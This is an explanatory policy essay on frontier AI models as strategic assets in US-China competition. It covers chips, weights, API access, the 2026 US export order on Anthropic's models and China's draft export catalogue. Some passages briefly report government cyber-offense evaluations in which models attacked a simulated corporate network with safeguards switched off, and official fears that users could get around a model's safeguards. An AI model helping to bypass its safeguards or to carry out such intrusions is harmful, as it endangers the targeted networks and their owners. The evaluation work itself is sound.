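# Frontier AI Models as National Strategic Assets, and What This Means for US-China Competition

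## What makes a technology a strategic asset

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a small number of companies in the United States and China build them. Both governments have claimed a say over who may use these models. The usual argument is that the models are strategic assets, meaning technologies whose effects on national power are so large, and so poorly handled by firms acting alone, that the state should not leave them to firms. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes advanced AI as a national asset rather than ordinary commercial software. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) doubts that a state could keep such an asset to itself. It argues that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, which require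 a government licence before goods, technology or access may pass to foreigners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that treating access as a security matter focuses attention on closed models, when human skills and infrastructure deserve more of it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe and arm in turn. Part of the disagreement is about the word "strategic", which people seldom define even though technologies given that label attract money and attention.

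### What there is to guard

Another part of the quarrel is that "the model" can mean several different things, and they do not move in the same way.

Chips are the part of frontier AI that customs officers can inspect. They supply most of the compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run models. Copying an advanced chip would require rebuilding a supply chain in which some stages depend on a single firm. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy research institute IAPS, traces that chain from ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, through TSMC in Taiwan, with about 90 percent of leading-edge logic production, to Nvidia, with an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that the data centres that hold the chips are hard to hide.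 But developers can use chips located in another country without moving them across a border. According to *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, American policy allowed Chinese developers to work on advanced chips in offshore data centres, and Chinese engineers carried hard drives of model software and training data through Southeast Asian airports.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, those would fit on a single hard drive. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares weights with nuclear technology and notes that weights can travel around the world within hours. Some developers release open-weight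 models, whose weights anyone may download and run, and they cannot recall the copies afterward.

Training know-how is knowing which data to use, which experiments failed and how to keep a very large training run from crashing. It leaves a company through published papers, shared code and employees who change jobs. A competitor can also recover some of it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. Governments have a poor record of holding back knowledge that people can write down. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but Woodward and Rogoyski recall that academic publication and open-source software spread it anyway, and that Washington had largely given up the controls by 2000.

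The staff who hold the know-how can leave. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their undergraduate degrees in China, and that a growing share stay there to work. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford University's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. A government can refuse a visa, but it has few lawful ways to make an engineer stay. Controls on other parts of the technology can also affect staff unintentionally. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that a strict control on weights would bar a laboratory's own foreign employees from the model, including some it needs to fix security faults.

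Most users have only access to a model. With API access, a customer sends questions and receives answers over a network while the owner keeps the weights. The owner can end this access within hours, as the American developer Anthropic did for two models in June 2026 on a government order. While it lasts, though, access may give a rival much of what it wants. Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, points out that a user in a restricted country could try to get missile guidance code from an American model without holding its weights.

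### Ding and Dafoe's test

The most careful attempt to say when "strategic" is the right word predates all of this. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tie the term to "important rivalrous externalities", effects that firms or military organisations will not handle well for the nation if left to themselves. They put it as a formula:

Strategic Level of Asset = Importance × Externality × Nationalization

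Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others, so the decision-maker does not take it into account. Ding and Dafoe use "nationalization" to mean the degree to which these effects help one nation against another, not the state taking over a company.

Because the formula multiplies, a score near zero on any factor brings the whole near zero. An infantry platoon cannot do without its M240 machine guns, but almost any country can build or buy them, so they are important and not strategic. Ding and Dafoe sort further cases in the same way, treating each factor as a simple yes or no for the purpose:

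| Source of the externality | Important, but no externality | Externality, but not rivalrous | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, the 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines since 1945 |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology since 1980 |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits since 1980 |

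The rows correspond to three logics, or ways in which an externality can arise.

The cumulative logic covers assets with high barriers to entry, where early entrants accumulate experience, scale and capital. Private investors put less into these assets than would be best for the nation, because the upfront cost is large and returns are slow to arrive. Aircraft engines are the standard example. Ding and Dafoe found that China's defence firms still lagged the leading producers despite government support, because research costs were high and the learning curve was steep.

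Under the infrastructure logic, an asset is strategic when it benefits a whole economy or military but no single firm or military branch gains enough from it to invest adequately. For example, Germany had better radar than Britain early on. The German navy began work on it in the early 1930s but shared nothing with the air force, and nobody set up a liaison between the radar units and the fighters. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters went up to meet it. Britain had built a working air defence system around its weaker radar.

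Dependency is the risk that a country will be cut off from a good it needs. It arises where supply is concentrated, substitutes are few, and individual buyers do not bear the nation's loss if deliveries stop. Before the First World War, Germany's explosives makers relied on nitrates from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply. The British blockade then stopped the shipments, and Germany might have lost the war much earlier if its chemists had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

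To see whether the test improves on instinct, Ding and Dafoe applied it to the American lists of "critical technologies" from the late 1980s, when the United States was competing with Japan. The people who drew up those lists mostly ranked technologies by usefulness and rarely considered whether state involvement would add anything. One official count of the high-technology trade deficit included scales and cash registers. The defence establishment overlooked Avtex, an apparel company that was the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, until Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing. These examples are well chosen, but they are only illustrations. Ding and Dafoe themselves say the history cannot prove that states that pick their strategic assets better grow more powerful, because too much else was going on.

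### Chips, weights and access under the test

Ding and Dafoe wrote before ChatGPT's release and considered AI broadly, with some attention to its hardware. The parts of a frontier model differ in how strategic they are when assessed separately.

Chips score high on every factor. According to figures cited by IAPS, OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. A company that sells chips abroad collects the revenue but bears none of the military consequences if the chips strengthen a rival. Similarly, a buyer that relies on one foundry does not bear the harm to the country if the foundry stops production. The effects are also rivalrous, because a chip can't be used in two countries' data centres at once. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States now has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Ding and Dafoe classify chips, like oil, as an asset to which all three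 logics apply.

These logics can conflict, which complicates policy. American firms held around half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Withholding the equipment exploits China's dependency, but it also reduces those firms' sales and, as a result, some of the cumulative advantage that made the equipment worth withholding. European and Japanese vendors may fill the orders instead.

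Model weights are harder to classify, because closed weights are strategic assets only for a short time. If they are stolen, the developer loses some business, but its country may lose its lead, which is how long its best models precede equal models from the other side. The developer therefore has reason to spend less on protection than the state would like, which is why closed weights qualify as strategic. According to 80,000 Hours, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. If that holds, stealing a frontier model would put China roughly half a year ahead of where its own laboratories would otherwise be, provided it had the chips to run the model.

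When a developer releases weights openly, rival states can get them at the same time as everyone else, so the nationalization factor falls towards zero, much as it does for basic science. It may not fall all the way, because a country with far more compute can run far more copies. Most of the dependency logic also doesn't apply to open weights. Ding and Dafoe reserve that logic for goods a state must keep buying, and a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker's government decides. However, Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict future releases, which would leave countries that had relied on Chinese models with ageing copies.

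Customers must keep buying API access, so its strategic value comes mainly from their dependence on the supplier, and that dependence varies by country. A country with no frontier developer of its own may come to need foreign models for cyber defence and can lose access to them overnight. China has its own models, so it would lose less if cut off, though its laboratories would lose whatever they learn from distilling foreign models.

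A technology's strategic value depends heavily on how good its substitutes are. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, against a simulated corporate network with 32 steps from entry to full compromise. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged step 28.5, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. An open-weight model can thus replace the leading models for much of their work, but it is a poor substitute on the hardest tasks.

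A government that controls access to a technology has leverage over states that need it, because it can grant or withhold access to change what they do. This leverage weakens over time as those states build alternatives. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis afterwards. This led Europe, Russia and China to build their own satellite systems (Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou), at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect something similar with AI, and think American assurances will be even less believable because private firms own the models.

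### Nuclear weapons, oil, electricity

Most public argument skips the test and reaches for a comparison, and each comparison brings a policy with it.

The most dramatic comparison is with nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If he is right, the state should deny the technology to rivals, guard the sites and perhaps negotiate inspections. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the comparison stupid. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* quotes him as saying that a billion people own Nvidia graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family. Huang sells the chips and Amodei competes with the laboratories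 that want them, so both have a commercial interest in the dispute.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fits the history badly, because governments built the bomb and never let private firms own one, whereas private firms built frontier AI. Ding and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons may even score low on their externality factor, because states already bear all the costs and receive all the benefits. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, finds traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system that matches people at most intellectual work (definitions vary).

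Oil is a better analogy for chips. IAPS compares the two because compute is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both industry and armies. The policies that follow are securing supply, producing domestically and embargoing enemies. Japan depended on the United States for 80 percent of its oil before the 1941 embargo, which had devastating effects on its forces. But a rival under a chip embargo can keep using the chips it has already installed, whereas ships and aircraft need more fuel every day. Better algorithms also let the rival do more with those chips. IAPS cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched the 2023 model GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost, but adds that companies have so far used such savings to train larger models and serve more users.

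People who compare AI to electricity care less about who owns the technology than about its diffusion, or how it spreads through an economy, an army or other countries. Ding and Dafoe quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who calls AI "much more akin to the internal combustion engine or electricity than a weapon". On this view, the state should work on skills, standards and reorganisation. This work is slow; the steam turbine, which helped bring electric power into factories, arrived about a decade after the dynamo. Ding and Dafoe mostly agree with Horowitz's view, arguing that the infrastructure logic is central to what makes AI strategic and that dependency has received a disproportionate share of the attention.

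### Four degrees of state treatment

Even if a government concludes that frontier models are strategic, intervention may not be justified. Ding and Dafoe warn that waste and lobbying can do more harm than the original market failure. The policy options range from mild to severe.

The mildest option is for the state to protect the developer by helping with counter-intelligence and secure facilities. The company still decides what to build and whom to serve. An article in War on the Rocks (2025), a defence policy outlet, argues for this approach, comparing AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and claiming that transparency rules do nothing to stop Chinese espionage or sabotage.

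Licensing access goes further, because the government decides who may have the product. It can license chips, weights or use of the running model. The American order of June 2026 treated API access as a controlled "release", while an earlier rule covered only weights, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) describes a future in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system.

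A state can also direct the firm or own part of it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by the blogger jhallard, recounts how the US Department of War threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make Anthropic change its terms of service. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent of the equity of the largest AI companies, payable to a public fund. According to *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026), new companies would owe the tax once their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Chinese officials can already do much of this without holding shares. The Cairo Review calls their method "state steering" and lists procurement, model registration, compute allocation and administrative guidance among its tools.

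In its plain sense, nationalisation means that the state owns and runs a company, but some sources use the term more loosely. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalisation, and The Cairo Review includes private laboratories under close government oversight. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. A government could get close to the same result without buying anything if it took control of so much compute that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes. Either way, the government would have the chips and the weights, but the researchers could still resign. The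 Cairo Review says a nationalised Chinese laboratory that lost its best people might fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

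## What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Until June 2026, American export law restricted AI almost entirely by controlling chips. The Biden administration added model weights to the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. A year later, the Trump administration went further than the rescinded rule by requiring a licence even to let a foreigner use a model. China first addressed who may own an AI company, then turned to model weights in October.

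### The order of June 12

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The two share the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a much smaller group.

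The order applied to foreigners wherever they were. A French engineer working in California on a temporary visa counted as a foreigner, as did Anthropic's own foreign staff, but a permanent resident did not. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time. Asking them would not have been enough, because many customers had built the models into their own software. If an American firm's internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to Fable, that could also count as an export. According to the R Street Institute, the company had switched both models off worldwide by midnight. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

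The government said it was worried that people could get around Fable's safeguards and that foreign military intelligence services might exploit the model. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and who refused to fix it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other public models could do the same things. The company added that holding every developer to this standard would essentially stop new releases across the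 industry. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, found the facts unclear.

Anthropic did not dispute that the state should be able to stop a release. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had argued in an essay for such a power, provided that outside assessors found an unacceptable risk and the law guarded against political favouritism. The company objected to the procedure, because it wanted a process set out in statute and instead received a letter without specifics.

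Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26 it dropped the Mythos licence requirement for organisations on an approved list. The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also allowed those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use the model. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Mythos did not go on general sale. A week later, only some "trusted" American organisations had it, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

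In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler about the episode. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. He said the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter of this kind. Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also in Commerce, as the office that assesses models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

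### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a specified activity, with no public notice or comment period. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis for using one here was at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful, and most of its doubts concern extending export controls from physical chips to a model's answers.

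The letter itself is part of the problem. Commerce relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but barred every foreign national. It did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that fits better, because it allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

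American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A foreign Anthropic employee who handles the weights probably falls under this rule. The rule is harder to apply to ordinary users, who never see the weights, architecture or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

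Commerce's most likely defence is that access to a model gives away some of the technology if a rival can use it to copy the model, a practice known as distillation. The government could cite Anthropic's own complaint that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to its models. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's readable source code from its machine-readable object code, slowly and with difficulty, yet the rule on releases inside the United States excludes object code. If the possibility of extraction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one. A weakness of this comparison is that distillation is a routine way to train models and a laboratory can automate it.

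Rozenshtein suggests another route, which is to treat dangerous answers as the controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. But in its letter Commerce named the two models, not categories of answers. He also points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network, and this suggests that the law does not already cover them. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that the letter achieved even its own purpose. Gizmodo quotes him as calling it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

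Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce could not treat access as release and that a model's answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later but has not given up the power it claimed. At the July hearing, Kessler warned developers that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to keep a model from spreading, S&P Global reports.

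### Requests, a blacklisting and talk of shares

Kessler made that remark when Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. President Trump had signed an executive order in June telling agencies to set up a framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. The developer and federal officials would then choose "trusted partners" for early access. A company that stays out now has the example of Fable in mind, and Kessler's answer implied that companies should take that example into account.

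The White House made a similar request of OpenAI in the same month, asking it to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The request needed no legal authority, so the government avoided the arguments about the word "release", and OpenAI had no order to challenge in court.

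Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the military considers unsafe to rely on. Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in mid-June. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out of its building. These measures are hard to read as one strategy for a national asset. The Pentagon's threat in February to force new terms on Anthropic makes sense only if the military wanted its models. Yet the Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supplier, and by June another department was treating the models as too dangerous for foreigners to access.

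The Wire China reports that the administration also talked with OpenAI and other major laboratories about buying shares in them before they go public. It does not report any resulting purchases.

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

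### Manus and the summer talks

China's first big intervention of the year was against Meta's purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. Manus began as a Chinese start-up and moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about US$2 billion. The Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, then led a security review. In April 2026 the commission ordered Meta to unwind the purchase, even though Manus had moved its headquarters out of China.

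In early June, Chinese authorities tightened control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology, data or national security. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, China also opened investigations during the year into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control law.

Between early June and early July, the Commerce Ministry also met technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, partly out of fear that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese systems. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including unreleased ones. They also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. This account comes from three unnamed people, and neither the ministry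 nor the companies commented. A summary of a legal roundtable in May, published in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, gives the account some support. Chinese legal experts there proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and either withholding the most sensitive frontier models from public release or keeping them inside China.

### The draft catalogue of October 16

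The October draft was much milder than those proposals. The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In 2020 they added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business.

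China bans exports of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, counts 6 of the AI technologies as prohibited under the draft and 17 as restricted. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibitions would cover models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service; high-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure; software that generates and disguises malicious code; and certain systems for verifying whether media are synthetic. The restricted items include chip design, technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, voiceprint recognition and the translation of minority languages.

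A large model can fall into the restricted class because of its training data or its power, and either is enough on its own. The data test covers models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. Chinese regulators define it broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model is exempt from this test if the important data are lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and the developer meets further conditions, including that the model does not reproduce them.

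There are three tests of power, and meeting any one of them is enough:

- **Training compute** of at least 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the largest Chinese models at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. No released Chinese model had reached it by October 20.
- **Size** of at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 qualify, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0.
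- **A place in the global top ten** at the time of export, in public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

The compute test copies a figure from American rules and currently applies to nobody, so the rules rely mostly on the size test. Because Chinese developers are short of chips, many build models that activate only a small part of the network for any one task. These models use less compute in training than their size suggests, so a size test can catch some that a compute test would miss. A developer could still avoid the size test by staying just under 2 trillion parameters, but the trend is towards larger models, and Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion. The top-ten test is the vaguest, since the ministries named no ranking body and the rankings often disagree. It also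 depends on competitors' progress, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next because other companies had overtaken it.

If a model meets one of these tests, the licence requirement covers its weights, important versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and use. A company that sold only the training methods to a foreign partner would still need a licence.

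What the company does with the model then decides the rest. The ministry set this out in a series of answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026):

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from China through an API, an app, a website or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
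| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Ordinary licence |
| Shares weights or research that are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. On this view, a foreign customer who asks a model questions receives no technology. American lawyers made almost exactly the same argument against the Fable order. But the ministry's answer on APIs covered only restricted models, and a model trained on core data is classed as prohibited rather than restricted, so a developer could not safely assume that it was allowed to serve such a model to foreigners.

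With an automatic licence, a company can in practice export as soon as it has reported the export, so it faces almost no restriction. The state gets a record of what is leaving and a procedure it could later make less automatic. Besides first releases of open-source technology and company-run data centres abroad, the ministry listed chip manufacture overseas, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public work also gives developers a reason to publish large models quickly, before the final rules arrive.

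The announcement's registration rule took effect immediately. Since October 16, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, and exports already under way must be registered too. The rule covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it to a foreign user, and transferring control of its Chinese owner to a foreigner, and the ministry can add further cases by notice. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue included this requirement, and the rule on foreign control turns the Manus decision into a standing procedure. If the final catalogue keeps the draft's terms, a sale like that of Manus would need an export licence, wherever the start-up was headquartered.

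Registration has not stopped open releases so far. On October 22, China's state broadcaster said through one of its accounts that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, as IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports. A state broadcaster has good reason to publicize the cases that went smoothly. Public consultation closed on November 15. The registration requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect, and the proposed bans and licences do not apply before then.

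The ministry called the revision routine and said it did not target any particular country. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), thought it was "more than routine maintenance" because the new entries cover industries in which China has a growing advantage. The registration rule supports his view, since a ministry that was only updating a list would not need to know about every pending deal.

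### What each state took hold of

The measures fall on different parts of the technology, and at different points on the scale from protection to nationalisation.

| Measure | What it controls | Degree of state treatment | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export order on Fable and Mythos | Access | Licensing | Withdrawn June 30 |
| US early-access order and GPT-5.6 request | Timing and first users of a release | Informal licensing | Voluntary |
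| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Military purchases | Direction, through the state's buying power | In court in mid-June |
| US talks on shares in OpenAI and others | Ownership | Part ownership | Reported talks |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls | Direction, without legal force | Voluntary |
| Chinese order on Manus | Ownership | Direction | Meta's deal reversed |
| Chinese rules on overseas deals | Investment | Direction | In force since June |
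| Chinese draft catalogue | Weights and know-how | Licensing | Draft; registration in force |
| Chinese state AI fund and DeepSeek | Ownership | Part ownership | Reported talks |

Washington restricted access to models but had no standing rule on weights, while Beijing proposed to license weights and did not restrict access. The companies' business models explain much of this difference. American laboratories keep their weights and sell API access, so access is where the government can intervene. Most of China's leading developers publish their weights to win users abroad, and a ban on foreign access would make little sense when foreigners can download the models. Beijing can still act before publication, and the draft would require registration and a licence at that stage.

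The two governments' approaches are most alike on ownership. The Wire China discusses the American talks about the government taking shares in AI companies alongside reports that China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was finalising an investment in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Either investment would make the state a part-owner with a financial interest in the company's success, though neither government has nationalised a laboratory.

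Washington's procedures compare less well with Beijing's than one might expect. China published numerical thresholds and took comments for a month, while the United States sent one company a confidential letter that took effect the same evening. But Beijing also settled the Manus case by order, held its summer talks in private and imposed registration without notice, and its top-ten test gives officials wide discretion. In the United States, at least, the government was challenged in court within eleven days.

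Protecting the developer, the mildest treatment, hardly appears in either country's record. If a model's theft would harm the nation, one would expect the state to start by helping to guard it. In the summer, Beijing discussed harsher penalties for theft, but the draft's 23 items do not include them. The closest American measure is Anthropic's promise to find security risks and report malicious activity, which leaves the work of protection to the company.

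## The case for securing frontier models as national assets

Both governments improvised in 2026, but Americans had been arguing for state control of frontier AI for at least two years before that. They predict that if AI systems come to do scientific and military work better than people, the first country to have them could overpower the rest, and that no government would leave that kind of power to a company. They agree on most of this argument but disagree about who should own the models.

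### Aschenbrenner, the commission and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option. He argues that democracies put elected governments in charge of the military and that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon there is, so a company's chief executive should not command it alone.

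Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture between cloud providers, laboratories and the state, rather than a government purchase of the laboratories. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for much of the computing. He points out that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons are never allowed to possess a finished one. In an interview from the same month, quoted in *Control Plane*, he described a minimum version in which intelligence agencies run the laboratories' security.

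Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, formally proposed a similar idea. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

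In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as the Manhattan and Apollo projects did, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". ThePrint reported that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave faster permits for data centres as an example of what a partnership could do. Faster permits would be useful, but they are a much smaller step than a new Manhattan Project. The recommendation doesn't specify who would own the resulting model or who could decide to switch it off.

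Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to lead in powerful AI, but his proposals don't require state ownership. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in the technology and use it to achieve "robust military superiority" and to offer more and more countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares the passage about this offer with Aschenbrenner's more military language. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei argued that chip controls could make the United States and its allies the only countries with the most powerful systems, at least for a time. In 2026 he accepted that the state should be able to stop a dangerous release, and later that companies should pace frontier development, but under both proposals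 the companies would keep their models.

Amodei's position also suits a company that wants to keep its product. Aschenbrenner would answer that a private owner can't protect it. The disagreement comes down to how much of the following argument one accepts:

1. More capable AI gives a country military, cyber and economic power.
2. The advantage compounds, because AI speeds up AI research.
3. Companies spend too little on security and will sell to anyone.
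4. States will therefore step in.
5. A state can do so without slowing the work.

Amodei can do without the last step, since he doesn't ask the government to run anything. Aschenbrenner's project needs all five.

### From capability to power

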